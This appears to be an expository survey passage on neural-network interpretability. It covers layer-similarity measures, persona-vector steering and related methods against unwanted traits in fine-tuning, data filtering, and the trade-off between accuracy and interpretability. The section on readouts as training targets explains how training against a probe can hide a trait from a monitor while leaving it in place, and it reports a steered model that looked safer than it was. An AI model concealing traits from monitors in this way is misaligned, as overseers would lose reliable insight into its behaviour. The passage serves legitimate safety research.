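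Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, turned this observation into a measurement. Jason Yosinski, the first author of the 2015 argument, was one of them. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, compares two layers by their activations on the same set of inputs:

1. For each layer, find the directions in which its activations vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variation. The rest is mostly noise.
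2. Find a weighted sum of the first layer's directions and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Then find the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. Average the correlations ρ1, ρ2, …, ρk, where k is the number of directions in the smaller layer.

Correlations of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 give a similarity of 0.8.

The weighted sums make it possible to match two networks that do the same thing with different units. For the four inputs of "exclusive or", h1 is 0, 1, 1, 2 and h2 is 0, 0, 0, 1. Suppose another network has the units g1 = h1 + h2 and g2 = h1 − h2, with activations 0, 1, 1, 3 and 0, 1, 1, 1. No unit in one network matches a unit in the other, but (g1 + g2)/2 is h1 and (g1 − g2)/2 is h2, so the similarity is 1.

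Raghu and colleagues trained two networks to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and compared each layer at many points in training with its final version. Layers near the input reached their final form first, and the others broadly followed in order, except at the very top. A network for text showed a similar pattern. However, the measure ignores any reversible mixing of units, so a layer can count as settled while its individual units are still changing roles.

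They used the order to propose *Freeze Training*, which stops updating each layer in turn, starting from the bottom. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would stop after a tenth of the training time, the second after two tenths, and so on, so each layer would train for 55% of the time on average. If all layers need the same amount of computation, this removes 45% of the work of computing derivatives. That work typically makes up about two thirds of a training step, so total computation would fall by around 30%.

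Raghu and colleagues report that freezing layers saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. They plot curves averaged over ten runs but don't state the size of either gain. They compare the effect to early stopping, a common way to prevent overfitting by ending training sooner, except that each layer stops at a different point. They did not try freezing the layers in a different order, so the better accuracy might come from updating the layers less rather than from the order in which they were frozen. The saving in computation does depend on the order, because derivatives are computed from the output backwards. The computation can stop at the lowest layer that is still training, but it has to pass through any frozen layers above it.

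### Steering a model while it learns

Developers of language models usually adapt a finished model by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples may teach an unwanted trait along with the wanted skill. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this with *persona vectors*, directions in a layer's activations that correspond to traits such as flattering the user (sycophancy) or making things up (hallucination). To find one, they average a layer's activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that show its opposite. In *preventative steering*, they add a multiple of this vector v to the layer's activations h throughout fine-tuning:

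new h = h + εv

They stop adding it once the model is in use.

Counterintuitively, adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose the model fits the training examples best when its activation along the trait's direction is 3, and that activation starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises it by 2. If the vector supplies 2, the total is already 3, so training leaves the model's own activation at 1. If the vector supplies 3, the total is 4, so training lowers the model's own activation to 0.

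In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied the method in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on "evil" answers, such as one recommending psychological manipulation in reply to a question about open-mindedness. Another language model then scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers to new questions were, from 0 to 100. The average was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 with ε = 1, 33.3 with ε = 2 and 2.8 with ε = 9. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the protection depends on finding the right direction.

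To check the explanation, the researchers examined the training signal before fine-tuning. In the steered layer, it pointed towards more of the trait, and adding the vector reversed it. In a separate test without steering, they forced the part of the signal along the trait's direction to point away from the trait in every layer. After one pass through the "evil" data, the model scored 0.5 for evil instead of 90.0. Forcing that part towards the trait made a model trained on harmless data "evil" (97.7), but it also made answers much less coherent.

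The protection also makes the model learn less of what it should. To measure this effect, Grant and colleagues rewrote all the "evil" answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn. The share of capitals among its letters fell from 99.4% without steering to 50.8% at ε = 2, while the "evil" score fell from 91.9 to 37.5. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the trait, but it also blocked the capitals.

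*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a rival method that requires no knowledge of the layers. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out after training. In Grant and colleagues' main experiment, rotating three such prompts did about as well as the vector, with a score of 31.6. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prompts did far better than the vector, leaving a score of 0.9 against 55.8. The vector was clearly better at removing a trait that a model already had. When the researchers continued training an "evil" model on "evil" data, the vector lowered its score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, and the prompts lowered it by only 0.7.

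### Side effects of a persona vector

Chen and Andy Arditi had recommended preventative steering because models kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues confirmed this on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. As they raised the steering strength from 0 to 3, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points. They also used the HarmBench benchmark to measure how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table shows the trait scores at full steering strength and the effect of the hallucination vector on harmful compliance. Without steering, the trait scores were all between 89% and 100%.

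| Model | Sycophancy with steering | Hallucination with steering | Harmful compliance, without and with the hallucination vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0%, 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3%, 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2%, 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed the models' refusals far more than their hallucinations. This may be partly because the hallucination data had weakened refusals and steering counteracted that. The side effect was welcome in this case, but with the sycophancy vector, harmful compliance on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with the unsafe requests in another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be chance, but the large ones show that the hallucination vector affects more than hallucination.

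### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept, whereas steering adds it. The method uses the same kind of subtraction as amnesic probing, but at every step of fine-tuning and usually for several directions at once. It removes these directions from the derivatives as well as the activations, so the model cannot use the concept to lower its loss.

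*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods with others in nine experiments. In each one, the training data combined a trait the model should learn with one it should not. One dataset contained reckless advice on extreme sports, translated into French. The model should learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. A method that prevents all learning would do badly here, because the model would not learn to answer in French either.

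Among the existing methods, steering and inoculation prompts gave the best trade-offs on average, followed by concept ablation. A method that penalizes the model for changing its answers to unrelated questions did worst. The ranking varied a lot between experiments, and the averages are very uncertain.

In three of the experiments, a prompt could not bring out the unwanted trait before training, for instance because the model refused to produce hate speech or did not yet know a cipher. Inoculation prompts were among the weakest methods in these experiments, concept ablation was slightly better, and steering worked in two of the three. Knowing a direction inside the model can evidently help when prompts cannot bring out the trait. But the method that Riché and colleagues proposed worked in all three, and it doesn't require knowing where the model represents the trait. They first train an *adapter*,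 a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted trait, then attach it unchanged during the main fine-tuning and discard it afterward. The simplest version of the adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than steering did.

### Changing the data instead

The obvious alternative is to remove the bad examples. Riché and colleagues treated fine-tuning on clean data as close to the ideal result, but clean data isn't always available. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes that when the same examples contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour, filtering discards useful training signal and may leave little data. For example, if every French answer contains reckless advice, filtering out the reckless answers leaves no French to train on.

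Understanding the layers can also help find problems in the training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. They used sparse autoencoders to find concepts that occur more in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, which a model is therefore likely to learn. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to trick into harmful answers.

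Once a developer has found an unwanted concept, one option is to subtract it from the reward, the number that training tries to increase:

new reward = reward − λ × (score for the concept)

The score can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In theory, the best possible model under this kind of training gives each response a probability proportional to

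(original probability) × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Take β = 1 and two equally likely responses, one of which has a reward higher by 1 only because it is cheerful. Training makes the cheerful response e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. Subtracting 1 for cheerfulness makes them equally likely again.

To compare this with other remedies, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in the data for Llama-3.1-8B by altering the responses to 5% of the prompts. Correcting the reward, steering, inoculation prompts and filtering out individual tokens all reduced the traits substantially, but filtering was less reliable than the other methods for broad traits that are spread over a whole response.

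Filtering works better when the target is a body of knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on text without material relevant to biological weapons did not acquire that knowledge, and that even adversarial fine-tuning did not easily bring it out. A follow-up used sparse autoencoders to label individual tokens, trained low-compute classifiers on the labels, and filtered token by token. This removed the unwanted ability and harmed other abilities less than deleting whole documents did. Reading a model's layers improved the training data, and the filter became more effective as models grew.

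In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) calculate which data would produce a chosen structure inside a network. They estimate how much each measure of internal structure changes when a given kind of example becomes slightly more common. Inverting these estimates gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in structure. If increasing one kind of example's share of the data by one percentage point raises a measure by 2, then increasing it by half a point should raise the measure by 1.

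Wang and Murfet used this in a language model with three million parameters to speed up or delay the formation of the *induction circuit*, which continues repeated sequences. After "A B" has appeared once, the circuit predicts "B" following the next "A". They also trained networks to judge whether brackets match. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules disagree about a string like ")(", which has equal numbers but does not nest. Wang and Murfet changed the share of networks that learned each rule by reweighting the training examples.

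Loss and accuracy on the original training data could not distinguish the two bracket rules, so an engineer who watched only those numbers would have had nothing to tune. This is close to the benefit claimed in the 2015 argument, but the models were very small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a full version of the idea, in which developers monitor a network's internals during training, step in when a measurement leaves a range set in advance, and check the result. It reports that no published system does all of this at scale.

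### When a readout becomes a training target

The main objection to using readouts this way is that a measurement may stop working once the network is trained to change it. Alain and Bengio kept their probes from influencing the network. But for future work, they considered training a model so that some of its layers become less useful to linear classifiers, and asked whether this would handicap the model or whether it "would simply adjust without any trouble".

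Training a network against a probe could lower the probe's reading without removing the trait it measures. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 whenever the trait is present, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. The probe reads the first unit, and the loss now includes a penalty for a high reading. Gradient descent could remove the trait, or it could move the signal to the second unit, along with the weight of 2. In the second case, the output would stay the same and the probe would read zero.

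Later evidence partly supports the objection. Preventative steering changes the activations along the same direction used for the readout, though it doesn't penalize the reading directly. Grant and colleagues found that a model trained with the vector and one trained with prompts were about equally "evil", but the first gave a lower reading on the vector than the original model, while the second gave a higher one. Anyone using the vector to detect the trait would have thought the steered model safer than the original. They also found that a model could learn the trait almost as strongly when they removed the part of the training signal along the vector, so a single direction doesn't capture every way of acquiring the trait.

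The risk is greatest when the readout is part of the reward, because training then directly rewards the model for lowering the score. Bhalla and colleagues measured success by how many responses were judged to show the trait, rather than by that score, so a model that had only hidden the concept from the readout would not have passed. Filtering carries less of this risk when a fixed classifier scores the data before training starts, because the new model cannot change the scores.

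## Whether expressive power comes at the cost of interpretability

Engineers trained most of the networks described so far for accuracy alone, and researchers tried to make sense of them afterwards. The alternative is to build a network that people can understand from the start. Many researchers have expected such a network to perform worse, on the view that a model can gain expressive power only by losing interpretability. That view runs together three claims:

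1. Richer families of models are harder to understand.
2. More accurate models are harder to understand.
3. Forcing a model to be understandable makes it weaker.

Requiring an interpretable model doesn't always reduce accuracy, even when more expressive models are harder to interpret. Suppose a deep network and a list of three rules predict equally well who will repay a loan. The network is far harder to follow and comes from a far more expressive family of models, but using the rules instead loses no accuracy.

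### Families of models and single models

Expressive power belongs to a family of models. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call one kind of model more expressive than another if it can approximate at least every function that the other can. By this definition ReLU networks are more expressive than linear models, because a pair of ReLU units can pass a weighted sum z on unchanged:

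ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

A pair of ReLU units can pass a number z through unchanged, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. For z = 3 this gives 3 − 0, and for z = −3 it gives 0 − 3. A network built from such pairs can compute the same function as any linear model, so the richer family still includes every linear model that a person can understand.

Interpretability is a property of a single trained model, or of a description of it. Zhang and colleagues trained networks from the same family on real labels and on random labels, and only the networks trained on real labels could have a short explanation. The claim that more expressive families are less interpretable makes sense only as a claim about which models training is likely to produce. A richer family contains many more models that nobody can follow, and ordinary training does nothing to avoid them.

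Gambhir and colleagues argue that people who need expressive power have to give up interpretability. Expressive models are useful when the function to be learned is unknown or very complex, as with language, but they say an unknown or very complex model is by definition uninterpretable. They illustrate the trade-off with a chart that runs from simple fitted curves, which are easy to read but inflexible, to transformers, though they warn that the ranking is subjective.

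This argument has a weakness, because the complexity it describes comes from the function, not the model family. Any accurate model of a complicated function has to be complicated in some way, whichever family it belongs to, but a model from a rich family can still be simple if the function is. Sometimes the richer family even offers the shorter explanation, as with the folding function, which a deep network computes by repeating one step.

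Gambhir and colleagues also tie interpretability mainly to a model's form. They point out that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. That is true of a law with one parameter, but we can learn very little from the form of a large network until training has set its parameters, so most of what there is to understand lies in their values. They do make an exception for special values such as zero, which can simplify a model's structure. One of the main recent attempts to build understandable language models relies on this exception.

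### DARPA's chart and Rudin's reply

The claim about accuracy is well known largely because of a chart that DARPA included when it announced its programme on explainable AI. The chart plotted learning methods by accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The chart used to illustrate this trade-off was not generated from data, and its axes had no units. The experiment it seems to depict would also be strange, since it might compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 on a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at their results, correct any faults they find in the data and start again.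 An interpretable model makes those faults easier to find, so it can end up more accurate.

Rudin had seen this happen in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements, and in the end the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful inputs. This resembles the 2015 argument that understanding leads to better models, but here people came to understand the data rather than the layers of a network.

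Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. The long form also creates errors of its own. If people mistype 1% of the entries, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

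1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

so a complicated model can lose accuracy in use that it had in testing.

Rudin limits the evidence to structured data with meaningful features, which in practice means tables with columns such as age or number of arrests. Someone has to construct those columns, and Lipton said linear models often depend on that work. A photograph is a grid of brightness values, none of which means much alone. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and says only that some forms of interpretability can be built in there without losing accuracy. Rudin's examples refute DARPA's chart as a general law, but they provide little evidence about networks like AlexNet. For image networks, the better counterexample is Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1, in which ordinary design improvements made the last layer almost fully readable.

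### When a constraint costs accuracy

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy worked out in 2020 why some people observe a trade-off and others do not. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, they avoid defining interpretability. They assume that someone has already marked some of the models in a family as interpretable, and ask what happens when training may choose only among those. Standard learning theory divides the error of the chosen model into two parts:

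error = (error of the best model allowed) + (extra error from choosing on limited data)

Allowing fewer models cannot lower the first part, but it usually lowers the second, because a smaller set is less likely to contain a model that fits the training data well by luck.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a complication and can use either any neural network of a certain size or only short lists of rules.

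| | Best model allowed | Extra error, 200 patients | Extra error, a million patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| any network | 5% | 8% | 0.1% |
| short lists of rules | 7% | 2% | almost 0 |

With 200 patients, the network is wrong on 13% of new cases and the rules on 9%, so the constraint improves accuracy by four points. With a million patients, the error rate falls to 5.1% for the network and 7% for the rules, so the constraint lowers accuracy by about two points, and no amount of further data will remove that loss. If some list of rules were as accurate as the best network, the constraint would not lower accuracy however much data the hospital had.

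This fits Rudin's cases well. For tables with meaningful columns, a simple model is often about as good as any. For images and text, no known short list of rules comes close to a good network, and training data is plentiful, so a strict constraint should reduce accuracy. Large networks don't follow the theory exactly, though. A network design that Zhang and colleagues tested could memorize random labels, yet it did well on new photographs after training on the real labels, so a rich family of models can add much less error than its flexibility suggests.

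The analysis covers statistical error but not computation. This is a serious omission for language models, because a constraint may permit an excellent model but greatly increase the computation needed to find or run it.

### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured a tradeoff of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then reduced the share over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

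To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. They gave each unit and every other individual component an on-off switch, froze the switched-off components at their average activations, and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active components low. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measured its size by counting the nonzero weights that connect its components.

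The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Freezing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One unit in the first layer is positive for any opening quotation mark. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

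A different circuit decides whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues saw that longer lists dilute this average. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.04 over 50, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts an unexpected failure, even in other models, is much better supported than one that only fits known examples.

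In their experiments, setting more of the model's weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed made circuits smaller but predictions worse, so in this case forcing the model to be understandable did make it weaker.

Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both its predictions and its circuits. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, so it can represent more functions with fewer connections per unit. The wider family is more expressive, yet its models were easier to understand, contrary to the claim that more expressive families are less interpretable.

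Training on more text generally lowered the loss but made the circuits larger, so the more accurate model was harder to understand. Even for one design, the relation between accuracy and interpretability evidently depends on how the extra accuracy was achieved.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They did not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. Part of the inefficiency comes from their current methods, which leave many units unused. Gao and colleagues also doubt that sparsity alone will be enough to make models interpretable, because in harder tasks concepts were still spread over several parts of the model that also had other functions.

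Circuit size is also only a rough measure of understanding. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work explaining each in detail. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The explanation covers what these components do in that task, but they may do other things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that individual weights are easier to describe in sparse models than in dense ones, but most of the nonzero weights in their sparse models still failed the test.

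Sparse models can also be used to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary, and both models had only four layers.

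### A language model built on named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, reported a far lower cost in August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, leave most of the transformer as it is and add a *concept module* just before the final step. Normally the last list of activations, h, goes straight to the matrix that gives every possible next token a score. The module first splits it into three parts:

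h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known part is a weighted sum of 33,732 patterns, one for each concept the company had labelled in the training text, such as "sports". The unknown part is a similar sum of about 101,000 unlabelled patterns that the model learns by itself. The remainder is whatever the two sums miss. The final step is linear, so a token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

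Suppose the token "goal" gets a score of 2.5, of which 1.8 comes from known concepts, 0.5 from unknown concepts and 0.2 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues count known and unknown concepts together, so concepts account for 2.3/2.5, or 92%, of this score. By this measure, concepts accounted for 87.6% in their largest model, Steerling-8B, before instruction tuning. The share that people can name may be lower, because the unknown concepts have no names. In the example, it is 1.8/2.5, or 72%.

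To find out whether the module makes models weaker, they trained many small ones with and without it. Some predict the next token in the usual way. Others are diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. For each kind they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each amount of computation. The exponents of these curves imply the following reductions in loss for every tenfold increase in computation:

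| Kind of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| next-token prediction | 13% | 15% |
| diffusion | 11% | 15% |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module has a small, fixed effect and that the penalty for interpretability doesn't grow with scale. They warn against extrapolating the fitted curves, which would show the models with concepts overtaking the others. The list of concepts has the same length in every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that fades as they grow, which makes their improvement look steeper than it is.

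The comparison also covers a limited range of training compute. The models without concepts used at most 10^20 operations in training, while Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22, 760 times as many. Nobody trained a version of Steerling-8B without the module, so the module's effect on performance at that size is an extrapolation. The curves also compare models of the same kind, so they leave out any loss in performance from choosing diffusion. Madsen and colleagues chose it partly for interpretability. Masking trains the model to represent a missing token, which makes it easier to test how much each word of the input matters.

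Steerling-8B was compared with open models of similar size released between 2023 and early 2025, rather than with an otherwise identical model. Most of the open models had far more training. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Stage | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| before instruction tuning (seven tests, six other models) | 51.6 | 57.8 | 11% |
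| after instruction tuning (six tests, five other models) | 33.6 | 45.4 | 26% |

They base their statement that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation on the first row. There, Steerling-8B beat the two weakest models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and trailed the others by 8 to 16 points. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, it beat only LLaMA2 7B. The tests and comparison models differ slightly between the two rows, but the wider gap after instruction tuning deserves as much attention as the narrower one in the first row.

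Neither gap measures how much interpretability reduces ability, because the other models had more computation and different data. Madsen and colleagues also traced some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to ordinary mistakes, including too little mathematics and code in the training text. Still, the result shows that a model with a concept module can reach a useful level of ability, which nobody had shown at this size.

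One of their smaller experiments is more direct evidence of a trade-off. They tried leaving out the remainder, so that every prediction had to go entirely through the concepts, but the model lost so much ability that they kept the remainder.

### What each approach makes understandable

The two groups reach such different estimates of how much is lost by making a model interpretable largely because they want different kinds of interpretability. Gao and colleagues want to follow a computation from input to output, one connection at a time. Madsen and colleagues want to know which concepts contributed to an output, and they say explicitly that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. In their model, the transformer below the concept module has about 96% of the parameters and can be as opaque as any other.

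| | Weight-sparse transformers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What people can follow | the steps of a small task | the contributions to each token's score |
| Main measure | connections in a circuit | share of the score that comes from concepts, and three others |
| What stays unexplained | most behaviour outside the tasks | how the model decides which concepts are present |
| Reported cost | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | small in models trained with up to 10^20 operations |

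The concept module may be enough for someone who wants to know why a model mentioned football. Its constraint limits expressive power less than the other system's does, but the module tells us almost nothing about what the intermediate layers compute, which is what Yosinski and colleagues want to know. Two systems are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the loss of expressive power depends on how much of the computation people insist on understanding.

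It is also uncertain how well the labels describe the concepts. Madsen and colleagues had a language model compare each label with the tokens the concept favours most, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning. They also tested whether adding a concept's pattern to the activations makes the model write about that concept. After the main phase of training, this worked on average, but about a third of the 72 concepts tested did not become active at any strength. Training the model specifically to respond to such changes improved the results.

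### Whether the trade-off is an artefact of design

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, and that the conflict is only "an artefact of model design". They require an interpretable model to use concepts in the same sense as its users, base its predictions only on those concepts, and combine them in a way that people can work through.

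They accept that these requirements normally lose information. By the data processing inequality, the concepts cannot contain more information about the right answer than the input does, and the prediction cannot contain more than the concepts do. When the concepts leave out something relevant, a model that uses only concepts must be less accurate than the best unrestricted model.

Their remedy is to add a second, unrestricted part r, called the residual:

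f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)

Here c(z) gives the concepts present in the input z, and F is the interpretable part. Engineers train F alone, then train r to correct F's errors while keeping F fixed. Switching r off therefore leaves exactly the interpretable model that training F alone would have produced. Barbiero and colleagues also want a change in a concept to affect the full model's output just as it affects F's. Since r can be any network, the sum can represent any function that a network can.

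The "exclusive or" function shows what this achieves. Let the concepts be the two inputs and let F be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weighted sum with the smallest squared error has both weights at zero and always outputs 0.5. The residual then has to supply the rest:

| Input | F | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
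| (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The model is perfectly accurate and contains a fully readable part, but the opaque part computes all of the predictions. With the residual switched on, the model as a whole fails the requirement that people can work through how it combines the concepts, because r can be any network, however opaque. If r also uses information that the concepts leave out, the predictions no longer depend only on the concepts either. The design keeps both accuracy and interpretability, but in different parts of the model. This can still be useful, because people can see how much of a prediction F accounts for, but the trade-off remains for the computation in r.

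Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The model that used only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding a residual, which nobody can interpret, closed most of the gap, and their own design came closest to the ordinary model. In the abstract, they write that such models "match" opaque ones, but in the results section they report only that the models close most of the gap. With its residual switched off, their model was about as bad as the one that used only concepts, so most of its advantage came from the residual.

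The design does improve on an unrestricted residual. With an unrestricted residual, changing a concept affected the model's predictions only about a third as much as in the model that used only concepts, because much of the prediction came from the residual. In the researchers' design, the effect was about twice as large as with the unrestricted residual, and it was the same whether the residual was on or off.

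They also examined Steerling-8B, leaving out its unknown concepts. They scored how much the model's final activations depend on anything other than its strongest known concepts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). The score fell below 0.1 once they included about 500 of these concepts. That is a small share of the 33,732, but far too many for a person to consider for every word. When they limited the model to its 16 strongest concepts, few enough for a person to check, its predictions got worse.
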